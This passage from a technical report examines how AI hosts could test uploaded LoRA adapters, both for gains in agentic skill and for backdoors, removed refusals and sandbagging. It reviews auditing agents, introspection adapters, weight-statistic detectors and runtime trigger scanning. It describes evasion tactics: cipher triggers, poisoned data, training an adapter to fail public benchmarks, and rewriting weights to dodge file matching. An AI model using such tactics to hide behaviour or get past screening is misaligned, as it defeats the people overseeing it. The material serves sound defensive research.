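When Together AI or Fireworks AI merges an adapter at deployment, it still has the customer's file and can examine it. It also has more time for this than a server that fetches adapters on request, because a dedicated deployment can't begin until the host has assigned machines and loaded a whole model. Customers who already expect to wait might tolerate a few more minutes for a test.

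The host should run this test on the model that customers will use. Fireworks AI merges the weights at 16 bits and may then compress the result to 8, which could change the model's behaviour slightly. For separate adapters, the company warns that if a customer requests a configuration it hasn't approved for that exact version of the base model, the system can silently switch to a default one. The customer may then get the base model's behaviour without the adapter, and a safety test on such a deployment could approve an adapter that had never run. To avoid this, the host could first confirm that the adapter is loaded and changes the model's output on a fixed set of prompts.

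Merging can make records harder to interpret. Requests to a merged deployment at Together AI specify an endpoint rather than an adapter, so the host has to look up which adapter was merged into the model at that endpoint. At Nebius, a customer can replace the weights on an existing endpoint with a newer checkpoint, so the host would also need to record when each replacement happened.

The gap in screening is bigger when customers run full models on dedicated machines. Both Together AI and Fireworks AI accept complete fine-tuned models, which may contain an adapter that the customer has already merged. Fireworks AI requires the original model's Hugging Face address only if the customer wants to train the upload further, not just run it. Without that address, the host has to identify the exact base model before it can recover the adapter by subtraction, although the configuration file narrows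 the search. If hosts screened only files labelled as adapters, customers could avoid the test by merging first, so effective screening would have to cover full models too.

### Publishing and downloading adapters

Customers of Fireworks AI can publish their models in its public catalogue, where anyone with an account can deploy them. This makes screening more important, because one harmful upload can reach many users. Publication also gives the host a second chance to test a model. Fireworks AI could keep accepting private uploads after the existing file checks and require a behavioural test only before publication. That would cost less than testing every upload, but it would miss a customer who planned to misuse an adapter privately.

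Fireworks AI also offers downloads as a standard feature. One command fetches an adapter that a customer has trained on the platform and can also fetch the base model. Customers may need the company's copy of the base model because it can differ from the public version. Fireworks AI provides a short program for merging the two and explains how to compress the result for use on other machines. Customers who trained their adapters elsewhere usually have the files already, so the feature mainly matters for adapters trained at Fireworks AI. After a customer downloads the adapter and its base model, the company can stop serving the adapter but can't take back the copy.

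## Testing whether an adapter makes a model more agentic

To learn more than whether an adapter will run, a host has to give the model the same tasks with and without the adapter and compare the results.

### The with-and-without comparison

The test is an ordinary controlled experiment:

1. Choose a set of tasks that require tools, each with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.
2. Run the base model on every task in a fixed harness, with a fixed limit on steps and tokens.
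3. Load the adapter and run the same tasks again, changing nothing else.
4. Subtract the first success rate from the second.

In *TRACE* (2026), Kang, Suresh and colleagues ran a very similar test at Stanford. They trained adapters for two open Qwen models and tested each model with and without them, allowing at most 50 steps per task and 32,000 tokens of context.

The limits matter because an adapter can change how much work a task takes. *Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary LoRA adapter cut a small model's average run on one benchmark from 31 steps to 18. A tight limit would cut off the base model more often than the adapted one, so the measured gain would be larger than under a generous limit. A host comparing adapters needs to use the same limit for all of them.

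The host can take most of its tasks from public benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 of them to a common format, so a host would have to connect its harness only once. (Their "adapters" are conversion programs and have nothing to do with LoRA.) Benchmarks in use in 2026 include:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** 500 real software problems from GitHub. The agent writes a fix, and tests that it hasn't seen check the result.
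- **Terminal-Bench 2.0:** 89 command-line tasks, from systems administration to modernising old COBOL programs, according to *HARBOR* (2026), an unrelated paper on tuning harnesses.
- **τ³-bench:** 375 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page. It is the successor to τ²-Bench.
- **AppWorld:** everyday requests that the agent carries out in simulated apps. Programs then check what changed in the apps.
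- **BrowseComp-Plus:** difficult research questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents.
- **BFCL-V4:** a narrower test of whether the model picks the right function and fills in its arguments correctly, as SemiAnalysis describes it.

The tasks should be ones that the base model sometimes solves. Shi and colleagues also assembled Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks on which the best combination of model and harness they tried, GPT-5.5 with Codex, succeeded 28.0% of the time. A small open model might fail nearly all of them with or without an adapter, so the host would see no gain.

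Some tasks are broken. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys. Shi and colleagues audited their hardest candidate tasks and rejected about a third as broken. If a third of a host's tasks were impossible, a 15-point gain on the rest would raise the overall score by 10 points.

### Sample size and cost

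Suppose the host runs 200 tasks, and the success rate rises from 20% to 35%. With success rates p₀ and p₁ and n tasks, the standard error of the gain is

√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = √(0.0008 + 0.0011) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gain is 15 points plus or minus about 9. The adapter almost certainly helps, but the true gain could be as small as 6 points or as large as 24.

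This formula treats the two runs as separate samples. Because both runs use the same tasks, the host can often get a narrower interval by counting the tasks whose outcome changed. If the model with the adapter solved 40 tasks that the base model had failed, and failed 10 that the base model had solved, the gain would still be 15 points, but the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

Detecting small gains takes many more tasks. For a rise from 20% to 25%, 200 tasks give a margin of about 8 points, so the host couldn't rule out that the adapter did nothing. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,500 tasks. The simple formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent fails all 50 of its tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* uses the Wilson interval, which would run from 0% to 7% in this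 case.

An agent's score also varies from run to run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on 15 customer-service tasks, then 87% when rerun on the same tasks with identical settings. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must attempt every task five times. Averaging over these attempts reduces the noise.

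If each task takes 100,000 tokens, testing an adapter on 200 tasks takes 20 million. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, that costs $10. The host can reuse the base model's results, so testing 10,000 uploads would cost about $100,000.

If one base run is reused, any bad luck in it affects every later comparison. If the base model happened to solve 34 tasks instead of its usual 40, every adapter would look 3 points better than it is. Ten base runs would cost $100 in total and remove most of this error.

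The assumption of 100,000 tokens fits Surge AI's office tasks, but other tasks can take far more. Shi and colleagues used 226 billion tokens for about 0.3 million runs, or roughly 0.7 million per run. At that rate, the test would cost about $70 per adapter, or $700,000 for 10,000 uploads. Part of the difference may come from counting the same text again each time a harness resends the conversation. This repeated text costs less if the host reuses saved results. The host would also have to pay for the machines that run the agent's tools and, in tests such as τ³-bench, for a second model to play the customer.

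### Published gains

Kang and colleagues looked for skills a model lacked, such as finding the right record in a database, then trained a separate adapter for each by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues, at Alibaba Cloud, trained models to imitate successful runs. The table gives their results for a single ordinary adapter.

| Base model | Benchmark | Without adapter | With adapter | Source |
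|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | τ²-Bench | 32.9% | 40.3% | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | τ²-Bench | 50.0% | 55.4% | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 36.6% | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.0% | 71.0% | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | AppWorld | 28.0% | 53.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld | 36.3% | 60.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
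| Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 20.0% | 20.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 24.0% | 26.0% | Zhou and colleagues |

Both teams trained for the kinds of task they then tested, so a host with a general set of tasks would probably see smaller gains. The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of nearly 6 points by the simple formula, even with 500 tasks. The Stanford adapters are unusually large. Each has about 1.6 billion weights, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than ten times Cloudflare's limit.

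### Harnesses and tool names

A model's score depends heavily on its harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks with one harness setting and 6 with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness.

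Zhang and colleagues conclude that, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Shi and colleagues found that differences between models were about five times as large as differences between harnesses, but they compared models of widely different ability, from the very cheap GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A base model and the same model with an adapter are usually similar in ability, so a host testing an adapter should account for the harness's effect on the results.

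Using one harness for both runs cancels any advantage it gives them equally. It doesn't help if the harness happens to suit the adapter better than the base model, or the other way round. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why adding tasks can't solve this. They measure how reliably a test ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, their formula for one benchmark is

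reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/k + E/(nk))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to some models suiting some tasks better than others, H is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining noise. The test uses n tasks and k harnesses. As n grows, T/n and E/(nk) shrink towards zero, but H/k stays the same. If H is as large as M and the host uses a single harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5. On the leaderboards studied, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

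The same reasoning suggests that a host should run 50 tasks in each of four harnesses instead of 200 in one, which takes the same number of tokens. The tasks should also come from several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

The names of the tools can change the result of an agent test. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to imitate successful agent runs, then renamed the tools but kept the descriptions of what they did. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 46% to 51% with the original names. With two sets of new names, the untrained model scored 47% and 52%, while the trained model scored about 37% both times.

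A host whose harness used unfamiliar tool names could therefore conclude that an adapter made the model worse, even though it improved the model for the customer. The host could ask for the customer's list of tools and test the adapter with both the original names and new ones. The test with the original names would show how the adapter will perform for this customer. A gain that remained under the new names would suggest a more general skill, which could also help with tools the customer hadn't mentioned.

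### Skills that the tasks miss

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the harness. Zhou and colleagues found that the same training method added 25 points on AppWorld but less than one on BrowseComp-Plus with keyword search. A host that tested only one kind of task could easily miss what an adapter was good at.

An adapter can look harmless alone but be valuable in combination. The SLAaaT paper tested adapters for two invented formats, scrambled versions of the data format JSON and the programming language Python. The agent had to convert a data file and then write a program to process it, and some versions of the task used the invented formats. The base model completed 64 of 200 tasks. It completed 30 with the Python-like adapter always on and none with the JSON-like adapter always on. When the model could switch between the adapters and the plain base model as it worked, it completed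 116. A host that tested each adapter separately would have seen only worse results than the base model's.

Kang and colleagues saw a milder version of this. On τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.3% with one adapter and 48.2% with four adapters and a small program that chose between them for each token. A host that lets customers combine adapters should test the combinations customers actually use.

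Customers can also prepare for public benchmarks. Training an adapter on the test tasks could make it look more capable than it is, and a customer who wanted to avoid attention could train it to fail those tasks. Hosts therefore need some private tasks, and need to replace them from time to time. Detecting hidden harmful behaviour requires different tests.

### Base models that are already good agents

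On SWE-bench Verified, Kang and colleagues' full method, which combines several adapters, raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 26.0% to 41.0%, but raised the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B only from 68.0% to 73.2%. A rule that flagged gains above 10 percentage points would flag the first system but not the second, although the second solves far more problems.

The host should record both the gain and the final score. The gain shows how much capability a customer would lose if the host refused the adapter and the customer used the base model alone. That loss is small if the base model can already do the work. The final score shows how capable an agent the host would be running, which matters more when the host decides how closely to watch the traffic.

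### What to flag

Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of 10,000 uploaded adapters make their base models better agents, and that five of those 2,000 belong to people who plan to do harm. A host that refused every agentic adapter would turn away 399 ordinary customers for each harmful one. Reviewing all 2,000 adapters instead, at half an hour each, would take 1,000 hours.

The number of ordinary agentic adapters is also likely to grow, because they are becoming easy to make. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes an experimental rank-16 adapter that enables a small Qwen model to call tools in a voice assistant. Training it took 47 minutes on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. In *MARLAAS*, Yu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran ten training jobs for search agents in parallel on shared Huawei machines. With a 14-billion-weight model, all ten finished in under four hours.

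Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most products built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what AI can do, and that requiring all their makers to follow frontier safety practices may be neither feasible nor useful. Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems that are much more capable than their base model, especially in critical areas such as coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity.

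A host could apply this by flagging only adapters that improve the model in listed domains. Most customer-service and office adapters would pass, and the host could tell a flagged customer which result caused concern. But training in one domain can improve skills in another. For example, training Surge AI's adapter on office work also improved its programming. Coding is also among the most common commercial uses of agents, so listing it would flag many ordinary products. In cybersecurity, a company testing its own defences needs much the same skills as an intruder.

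Testing many domains also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 2.5% of adapters that bring no gain, and the errors are independent, ten tests will flag about 22% of these adapters at least once. To bring the overall rate back to about 2.5%, the host would have to lower each test's rate to 0.25%. With 200 tasks per test and a base success rate of 20%, the host would then flag only adapters that showed a gain of about 11 percentage points or more, instead of 8. Running ten sets of 200 tasks would also raise the cost to $100 per adapter.

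Another possible threshold is autonomy, or how long the model can work without help. The host could group tasks by length and find the longest ones the model completes at least half the time. This is closer to the concern behind *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, since a long unsupervised run gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. However, the customer's harness determines whether a person approves each action, so the same adapter could run under close supervision at one company and without supervision at another. Many customers also want agents for long tasks, and a harmful task may take only a few steps. A high autonomy score is probably a better reason to keep fuller records than to refuse an adapter.

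The host could also let verified customers run adapters that it would otherwise hold back. Goemans and colleagues suggest a similar exception for cloud monitoring, where a warning about dangerous content and a spike in computing could justify inspecting a customer's logs, unless the use fits a verified user's legitimate purposes. A known security company could then work normally, while a stranger with the same adapter would have to answer questions. But the host can't predict from an identity check what a customer will do later, and the check offers little protection if someone steals the account. Verification also burdens newcomers most. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing can favour established companies, and verification could similarly disadvantage independent researchers, such as the SLAaaT paper's only author.

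Domain looks like the best starting point, with verification letting legitimate customers clear a flag. Before flagging an adapter, the host should compare the adapted model with the other models it offers. Kang and colleagues' single adapter raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified to 36.6%, a large gain, but Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.0% without an adapter. A host that served both models would prevent very little by refusing that adapter.

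A sensible rule would therefore require a clear gain in a listed domain and a final score above that of any unmodified model the host already offers customers. This would clear most adapters for small models and focus attention on adapters for the strongest models, whose gains may also be the hardest to measure. Confirming a rise from 68% to 71% with a margin of 3 points would take about 1,800 tasks, or $90 per adapter at the assumed price.

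## Testing an adapter for harmful or hidden behaviour

A host can measure an adapter's skill by giving the model tasks and counting successes. Harmful behaviour is harder to measure, because whoever trained the adapter may have made the behaviour appear only under conditions the host doesn't know about.

The host also has to decide what to test for. An adapter can contain a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears in the prompt. It can remove refusals, so that the model helps with requests the base model would decline, such as writing a phishing email. It can also make the model a better agent, which is usually what the customer is paying for. Any of these properties can occur without the others, so testing for one may not reveal whether the adapter has the rest.

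Backdoors and missing refusals also endanger different people. A customer who removes refusals does so deliberately, and the possible victims are other people. A backdoor often threatens the customer, who may have downloaded the adapter from a public repository without knowing what was in it. Some attacks combine the two. The model refuses harmful requests as usual until a trigger appears, so it can pass an ordinary safety test.

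### An agent that audits models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that investigates a fine-tuned model and rates its risk from 0 to 10. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with general instructions for an audit and no extra training. Its tools let it:

- read training examples one by one, or get another model's summary of all of them
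- put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and count how many the model answers
- run a tailored version of HEx-PHI, for example with a suspected trigger added to each request
- write and run Python code, mainly to encode and decode messages

The team tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research. Two teach the model to answer anything when a certain standing instruction is present. Two teach it a cipher, so it answers harmful requests only when they are written in that cipher. Another mixes 1% adversarial examples into a harmless dataset. Two train the model to write insecure code, either always or only after a trigger, which can make it behave badly in other areas. The last trains the model on number sequences written by a misaligned model, so the data look harmless. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing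 in most of the attack datasets.

For comparison, the team used five harmless models it had trained: two on general instructions and answers, one on protein data, one on Kashmiri text, and one on insecure code written for teaching.

The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. With all tools and an alarm threshold of 9, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models and 1% of those of harmless ones. It caught every attack at least once, but the number sequences least often. For one cipher, it read a few encoded examples, worked out the code, and sent an encoded harmful request to the original and fine-tuned models. The original gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful one.

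| Tools | Needs training data | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | no | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | no | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | yes | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | yes | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions, standard benchmark | yes | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, tailored benchmark | yes | 47.7% | 57.6% |
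| All tools except Python | yes | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | yes | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Taking Python away made almost no difference to detection at a false positive rate of 5%, but at 1% it cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2%. That drop is probably due more to the small sample than to the loss of Python. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit, and a few high scores for harmless models can raise the threshold so far that most attacks fall below it.

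Some false alarms had understandable causes. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The auditor gave the protein model high scores because it classified the training data as containing false medical information. A host that used this auditor might therefore flag customers working in medicine, security or less common languages more often than others.

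Repeating the audit caught more attacks. Egler and colleagues had another agent read ten audits of the same model, investigate for itself and give a final score. With only training data and questions, this caught 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms, while a single agent caught 5.6%. A simple audit cost about $1, so the repeated version would cost at least $10, which is still cheap compared with the study's fine-tuning jobs, which averaged $120.

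The team tested only versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. None was a tool-use adapter, and the auditor questioned them with single messages rather than giving them long tasks with tools. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how well an auditor would do with agentic adapters for open models.

### Adapters that arrive without their training data

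OpenAI receives the training data when a customer fine-tunes a model through its service. A host that accepts an adapter from elsewhere receives only the weights and a configuration file, so it can't use most of the tools in the study. It can still run a standard benchmark, which caught 19.4% of the attacks, or ask the model questions, which caught 1.4%.

Without the training data, an auditor has little idea which tests to run. In one example from Egler and colleagues, the model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests on the standard benchmark and to 57% when a trigger was added. An auditor can find such a trigger by reading the training examples, but is unlikely to guess it. Reading the data without running any tests caught only 23.1% of attacks, so much of the data's value is in helping the auditor choose tests.

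Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are hard to detect, so a benchmark would probably do better against careless customers. If an adapter simply makes the model answer everything, the host will see this by sending the 330 requests to the model with and without the adapter. This test for removed refusals takes little compute, so a host could reasonably run it on every upload. Weakened refusals don't prove bad intent, because training on harmless data can also cause them.

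Companies that both train and serve adapters, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, could run the full audit on an adapter trained on their platform before it answers its first request. The audit would be less useful when the customer uses reinforcement learning, as Surge AI did for its office-work adapter, because the customer may run the tasks and the grading program on other machines. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples.

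A host could also require customers to submit their training data with the adapter, but it couldn't easily confirm that the adapter was trained on those data. Training a second adapter on the same data would cost money and produce somewhat different weights, so the host would have to compare the two adapters' behaviour rather than their weights. Many honest customers couldn't comply, because their data are confidential or somebody else trained the adapter.

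### False alarms among 10,000 uploads

Suppose customers upload 10,000 adapters and 100 of them are harmful. A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful ones would be caught at the study's detection rates.

| Test | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmful adapters missed | Harmless adapters flagged | Harmful share of flagged adapters |
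|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, with training data | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |
| Standard benchmark only | 19 | 81 | 99 | 16% |
| Questions only | 1 | 99 | 99 | 1% |

Screening adapters by asking them questions is hardly better than picking 100 at random, which would also turn up one harmful adapter on average. Even when all the tools are used, nearly two out of three flagged customers have done nothing wrong.

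The last column depends heavily on how rare harmful adapters are. If p is the share of uploads that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

harmful share of flagged adapters = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 10 adapters were harmful instead of 100, the full audit would find about 6 of them and still flag 100 harmless ones, so only about 5% of the flagged adapters would be harmful. Nobody has published a count of harmful adapters among those users upload to hosts, and a rate of 1% may well be too high.

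The false positive rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would mean roughly 500 false alarms instead of 99. The uncertainty is even larger because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models, and a host's customers train adapters for far more than five purposes.

These numbers make automatic refusal hard to justify, but they don't rule out screening. At half an hour each, a person could review the 155 adapters flagged by the full audit in about 78 hours. Repeating the audit first would remove some chance false alarms. It would help less with a case like the protein model, which the auditor is likely to misjudge for the same reason each time.

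### Asking the model what it has learned

A host without training data could try to make the adapted model describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a second adapter for this purpose. The auditor adds it on top of the customer's adapter, so each affected layer computes

h = Wx + BAx + B′A′x

where A and B belong to the customer and A′ and B′ to the auditor. To train it, the team made hundreds of versions of a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known peculiarity. One version mentioned tidal pools in every context, for example, and another made mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. The introspection adapter learned to make each version describe its own peculiarity. A host would have to train one such adapter for each base model, but could then apply it to every upload for that model.

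The team tested the introspection adapter on the 56 models from *AuditBench* (2026), which used rank-64 adapters to instil hidden behaviours and then trained the models not to confess them. An investigating agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% of the time with the next best tool. On nine models with cipher attacks like those in the earlier study, the adapter succeeded 57.8% of the time, and at least once on seven of the nine. Its output described these models as answering harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher.

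These rates come from an easier task than the auditing agent's 56.2%, although the numbers look similar. Every model in both tests had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make ten guesses on AuditBench and five on the ciphers. A host also needs to know how often the method would wrongly flag an ordinary adapter, which neither test measured.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. In one test, two sandbagging models with the introspection adapter attached described such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, while models with other hidden behaviours did so in 15.8%. One such answer is therefore weak evidence, and a host would have to compare an adapter's rate with the rates for many harmless adapters. The training examples also didn't include tool use, so it is unclear how well a model with an agentic adapter would describe its own behaviour.

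### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Running a model costs money and may miss the trigger. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in the weights themselves.

The product BA can be split into at most r separate effects. Each responds to one direction in the layer's input and changes the output along one direction, with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so it might appear as one unusually strong effect, while an ordinary task might produce several effects of more similar strength.

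Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, described a detector based on this idea in February 2026. It calculates five statistics for an adapter matrix:

1. the largest singular value
2. the overall size of BA, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
3. the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
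4. the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar and low when one dominates
5. the kurtosis of the entries of BA, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

For example, singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.71. Values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give a largest share of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.37. The detector would tend to treat the first pattern as more suspicious, but its result depends on all the statistics combined.

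The detector takes the five statistics from each of the four attention projections in one layer, 20 numbers in total. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags adapters that score above a threshold. The team calibrated it on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. They did this separately for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion weights, and the detector made no mistakes in any of these tests.

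This method suits a host that receives only a file, because it doesn't need the trigger, the training data or a GPU to run the model. An uploader can evade file-digest matching by rewriting the matrices A and B without changing their product, but this leaves all 20 numbers unchanged.

The detector had perfect accuracy on this test but might not work on real uploads. The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, a rare word fragment and the phrase "Important update:", and both had also appeared in calibration. The detector examined only layer 21, and all the adapters had rank 16. The harmless test adapters came from four datasets that had also supplied calibration adapters, and none was trained for agentic work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector, and they call its robustness against attackers who do an open question.

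The sample is also too small to show a low false positive rate. With no errors among 50 harmless adapters, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, 9,900 harmless uploads would produce nearly 600 false alarms.

### The same idea on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) tested weight statistics on adapters that classify prompts as attacks or harmless text. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 25 poisoned training examples, about 4% of the total, were enough for a reliable backdoor. The trigger was a citation of an internet standard. The classifier labelled every attack that began with it as harmless, but still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly.

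One statistic, which measures how much the size of the correction varies between the model's matrices, separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, however, its AUC was only about 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The random numbers used to start training affected the statistic more than the poison did. Of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, the best caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters on the larger model without flagging a clean one.

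Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them at rank 32, including the clean ones. The host can read the rank from the configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but with 20 base models and five common ranks, it might need 100 sets of calibration adapters.

Lelle also found that measures of how strongly one singular value dominates performed close to chance, which seems to conflict with the February results. The two studies used different models, tasks and backdoors. Lelle averaged each statistic over the whole model and judged it separately, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 numbers from one late layer. Both results could be correct, but a host couldn't assume a detector would work on a new base model without testing it there.

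Lelle's second method runs the model on known attacks with each of about 20 candidate phrases in front, and checks whether any phrase changes the classifier's answer. A threshold set on the small Qwen model worked without adjustment on the larger one and on a Llama model. The method caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the list included phrases similar to the trigger, and 25 or 26, depending on the statistic, when it didn't. For a second, longer trigger with no similar phrase on the list, one statistic didn't separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and the other clearly flagged two out of three.

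Choosing the phrases is difficult because models learn different things from the same trigger. The small Qwen model reacted to almost any citation that contained "RFC", the label for internet standards, while the Llama model reacted mainly to the word "per" at the start of the prompt. A classifier is also easier to test than an agent, because there is only one wrong answer to look for. A backdoored agent might send a file to the wrong address or delete a record, and a host that didn't know which to expect would have to watch for any unusual action.

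### Checking prompts while the adapter runs

A host can also accept an adapter it isn't sure about and watch for the trigger while the adapter is running. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each prompt before the model answers, using the r numbers that matrix A produces for each token. A shared server has to calculate these numbers anyway.

At each place where the adapter modifies the model, LoRAScan finds the largest size M that these numbers reach at any token in the prompt, and their average size m over all the tokens. It then computes

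s = M × log(1 + M/m)

This score is high when the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. If M is 10, s is about 24 when m is 1 and about 11 when m is 5.

Before deployment, the method runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a sudden jump stands out most clearly there. It also uses these prompts to set a threshold. This preparation takes about 12 seconds per adapter. After deployment, the method rejects any prompt whose average score at the selected places exceeds the threshold.

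Across 75 backdoored adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.59% of clean ones, adding about 30 milliseconds per prompt. Selecting the most stable places to monitor improved detection. Monitoring a random 5% of places caught only 54.94% of the triggers, and monitoring every place caught 81.24%.

Its 3.41% rejection rate on clean prompts would be a serious problem for agents. If a harmless run needs 30 requests and each has an independent 3.41% chance of rejection, about 65% of runs would be interrupted at least once. The errors are probably not independent, because every request repeats most of the previous one, so the real figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because an agent's conversation can be very long and more tokens give more chances for a high maximum. A host would have to calibrate the method on agent traffic, and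 could send suspicious requests for review instead of rejecting them.

Merged serving makes this harder because the server no longer calculates the adapter's numbers separately. Obidov and colleagues say that merging dilutes the signal. A host that did the merging could keep the adapter file and calculate those numbers at the monitored places, but it would lose a little of the speed gained by merging.

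LoRAScan is designed to counter backdoors and doesn't restore missing refusals. Backdoored versions of one DeepSeek model answered about 25% of harmful requests even without a trigger, and LoRAScan didn't change that rate. All 75 adapters in the test had backdoors, so the test doesn't show how many prompts LoRAScan would reject with ordinary adapters.

The host could instead try to repair a suspicious adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that suppresses the backdoor and leaves the base model unchanged. Building the correction took less than 20 seconds for every model and adapter tested. This might suit a customer who had unknowingly downloaded a poisoned adapter. But a customer who wanted the harmful behaviour would have no reason to accept the patch, and the host would need permission to change any customer's adapter.

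### Agentic skill

None of these detectors measures whether an adapter makes a model a better agent. An agentic adapter with no backdoor and normal refusals should pass them all, however capable it makes the model.

An adapter's weights do contain some information about its ability. *W2T* (2026) describes a program that predicts an adapter's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from its weights alone. The program learned from adapters trained on those questions with different settings. To predict agentic gains in the same way, a host would probably need many adapters with measured gains for each base model, and could measure those gains only by running agent tasks.

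Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to turn adapters back into written instructions for the skills they contain. If this worked, a reviewer could read what an adapter does. Their best method recovered about 40% of the key instructions when training had stored the original document in the adapter. For adapters trained only on behaviour, the common case, the models they trained to write the instructions recovered 1% to 2%.

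Running the adapter on real tasks worked much better. An agent compared the base model with the adapted one on the household text game ALFWorld and wrote instructions based on the differences. Giving the base model these instructions reproduced 58% to 71% of the adapter's gain. But when the skill was easy to guess, the agent could write equally good instructions by trial and error without the adapter, so the instructions don't always reveal what is in the adapter.

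The instructions also worked on models that couldn't load the adapter, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 5% to 55%. So ordinary text in a prompt can give a model at least some of what an agentic adapter adds, and a host that screened only adapter files would never test that text.

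## Logging requests and withdrawing an adapter in service

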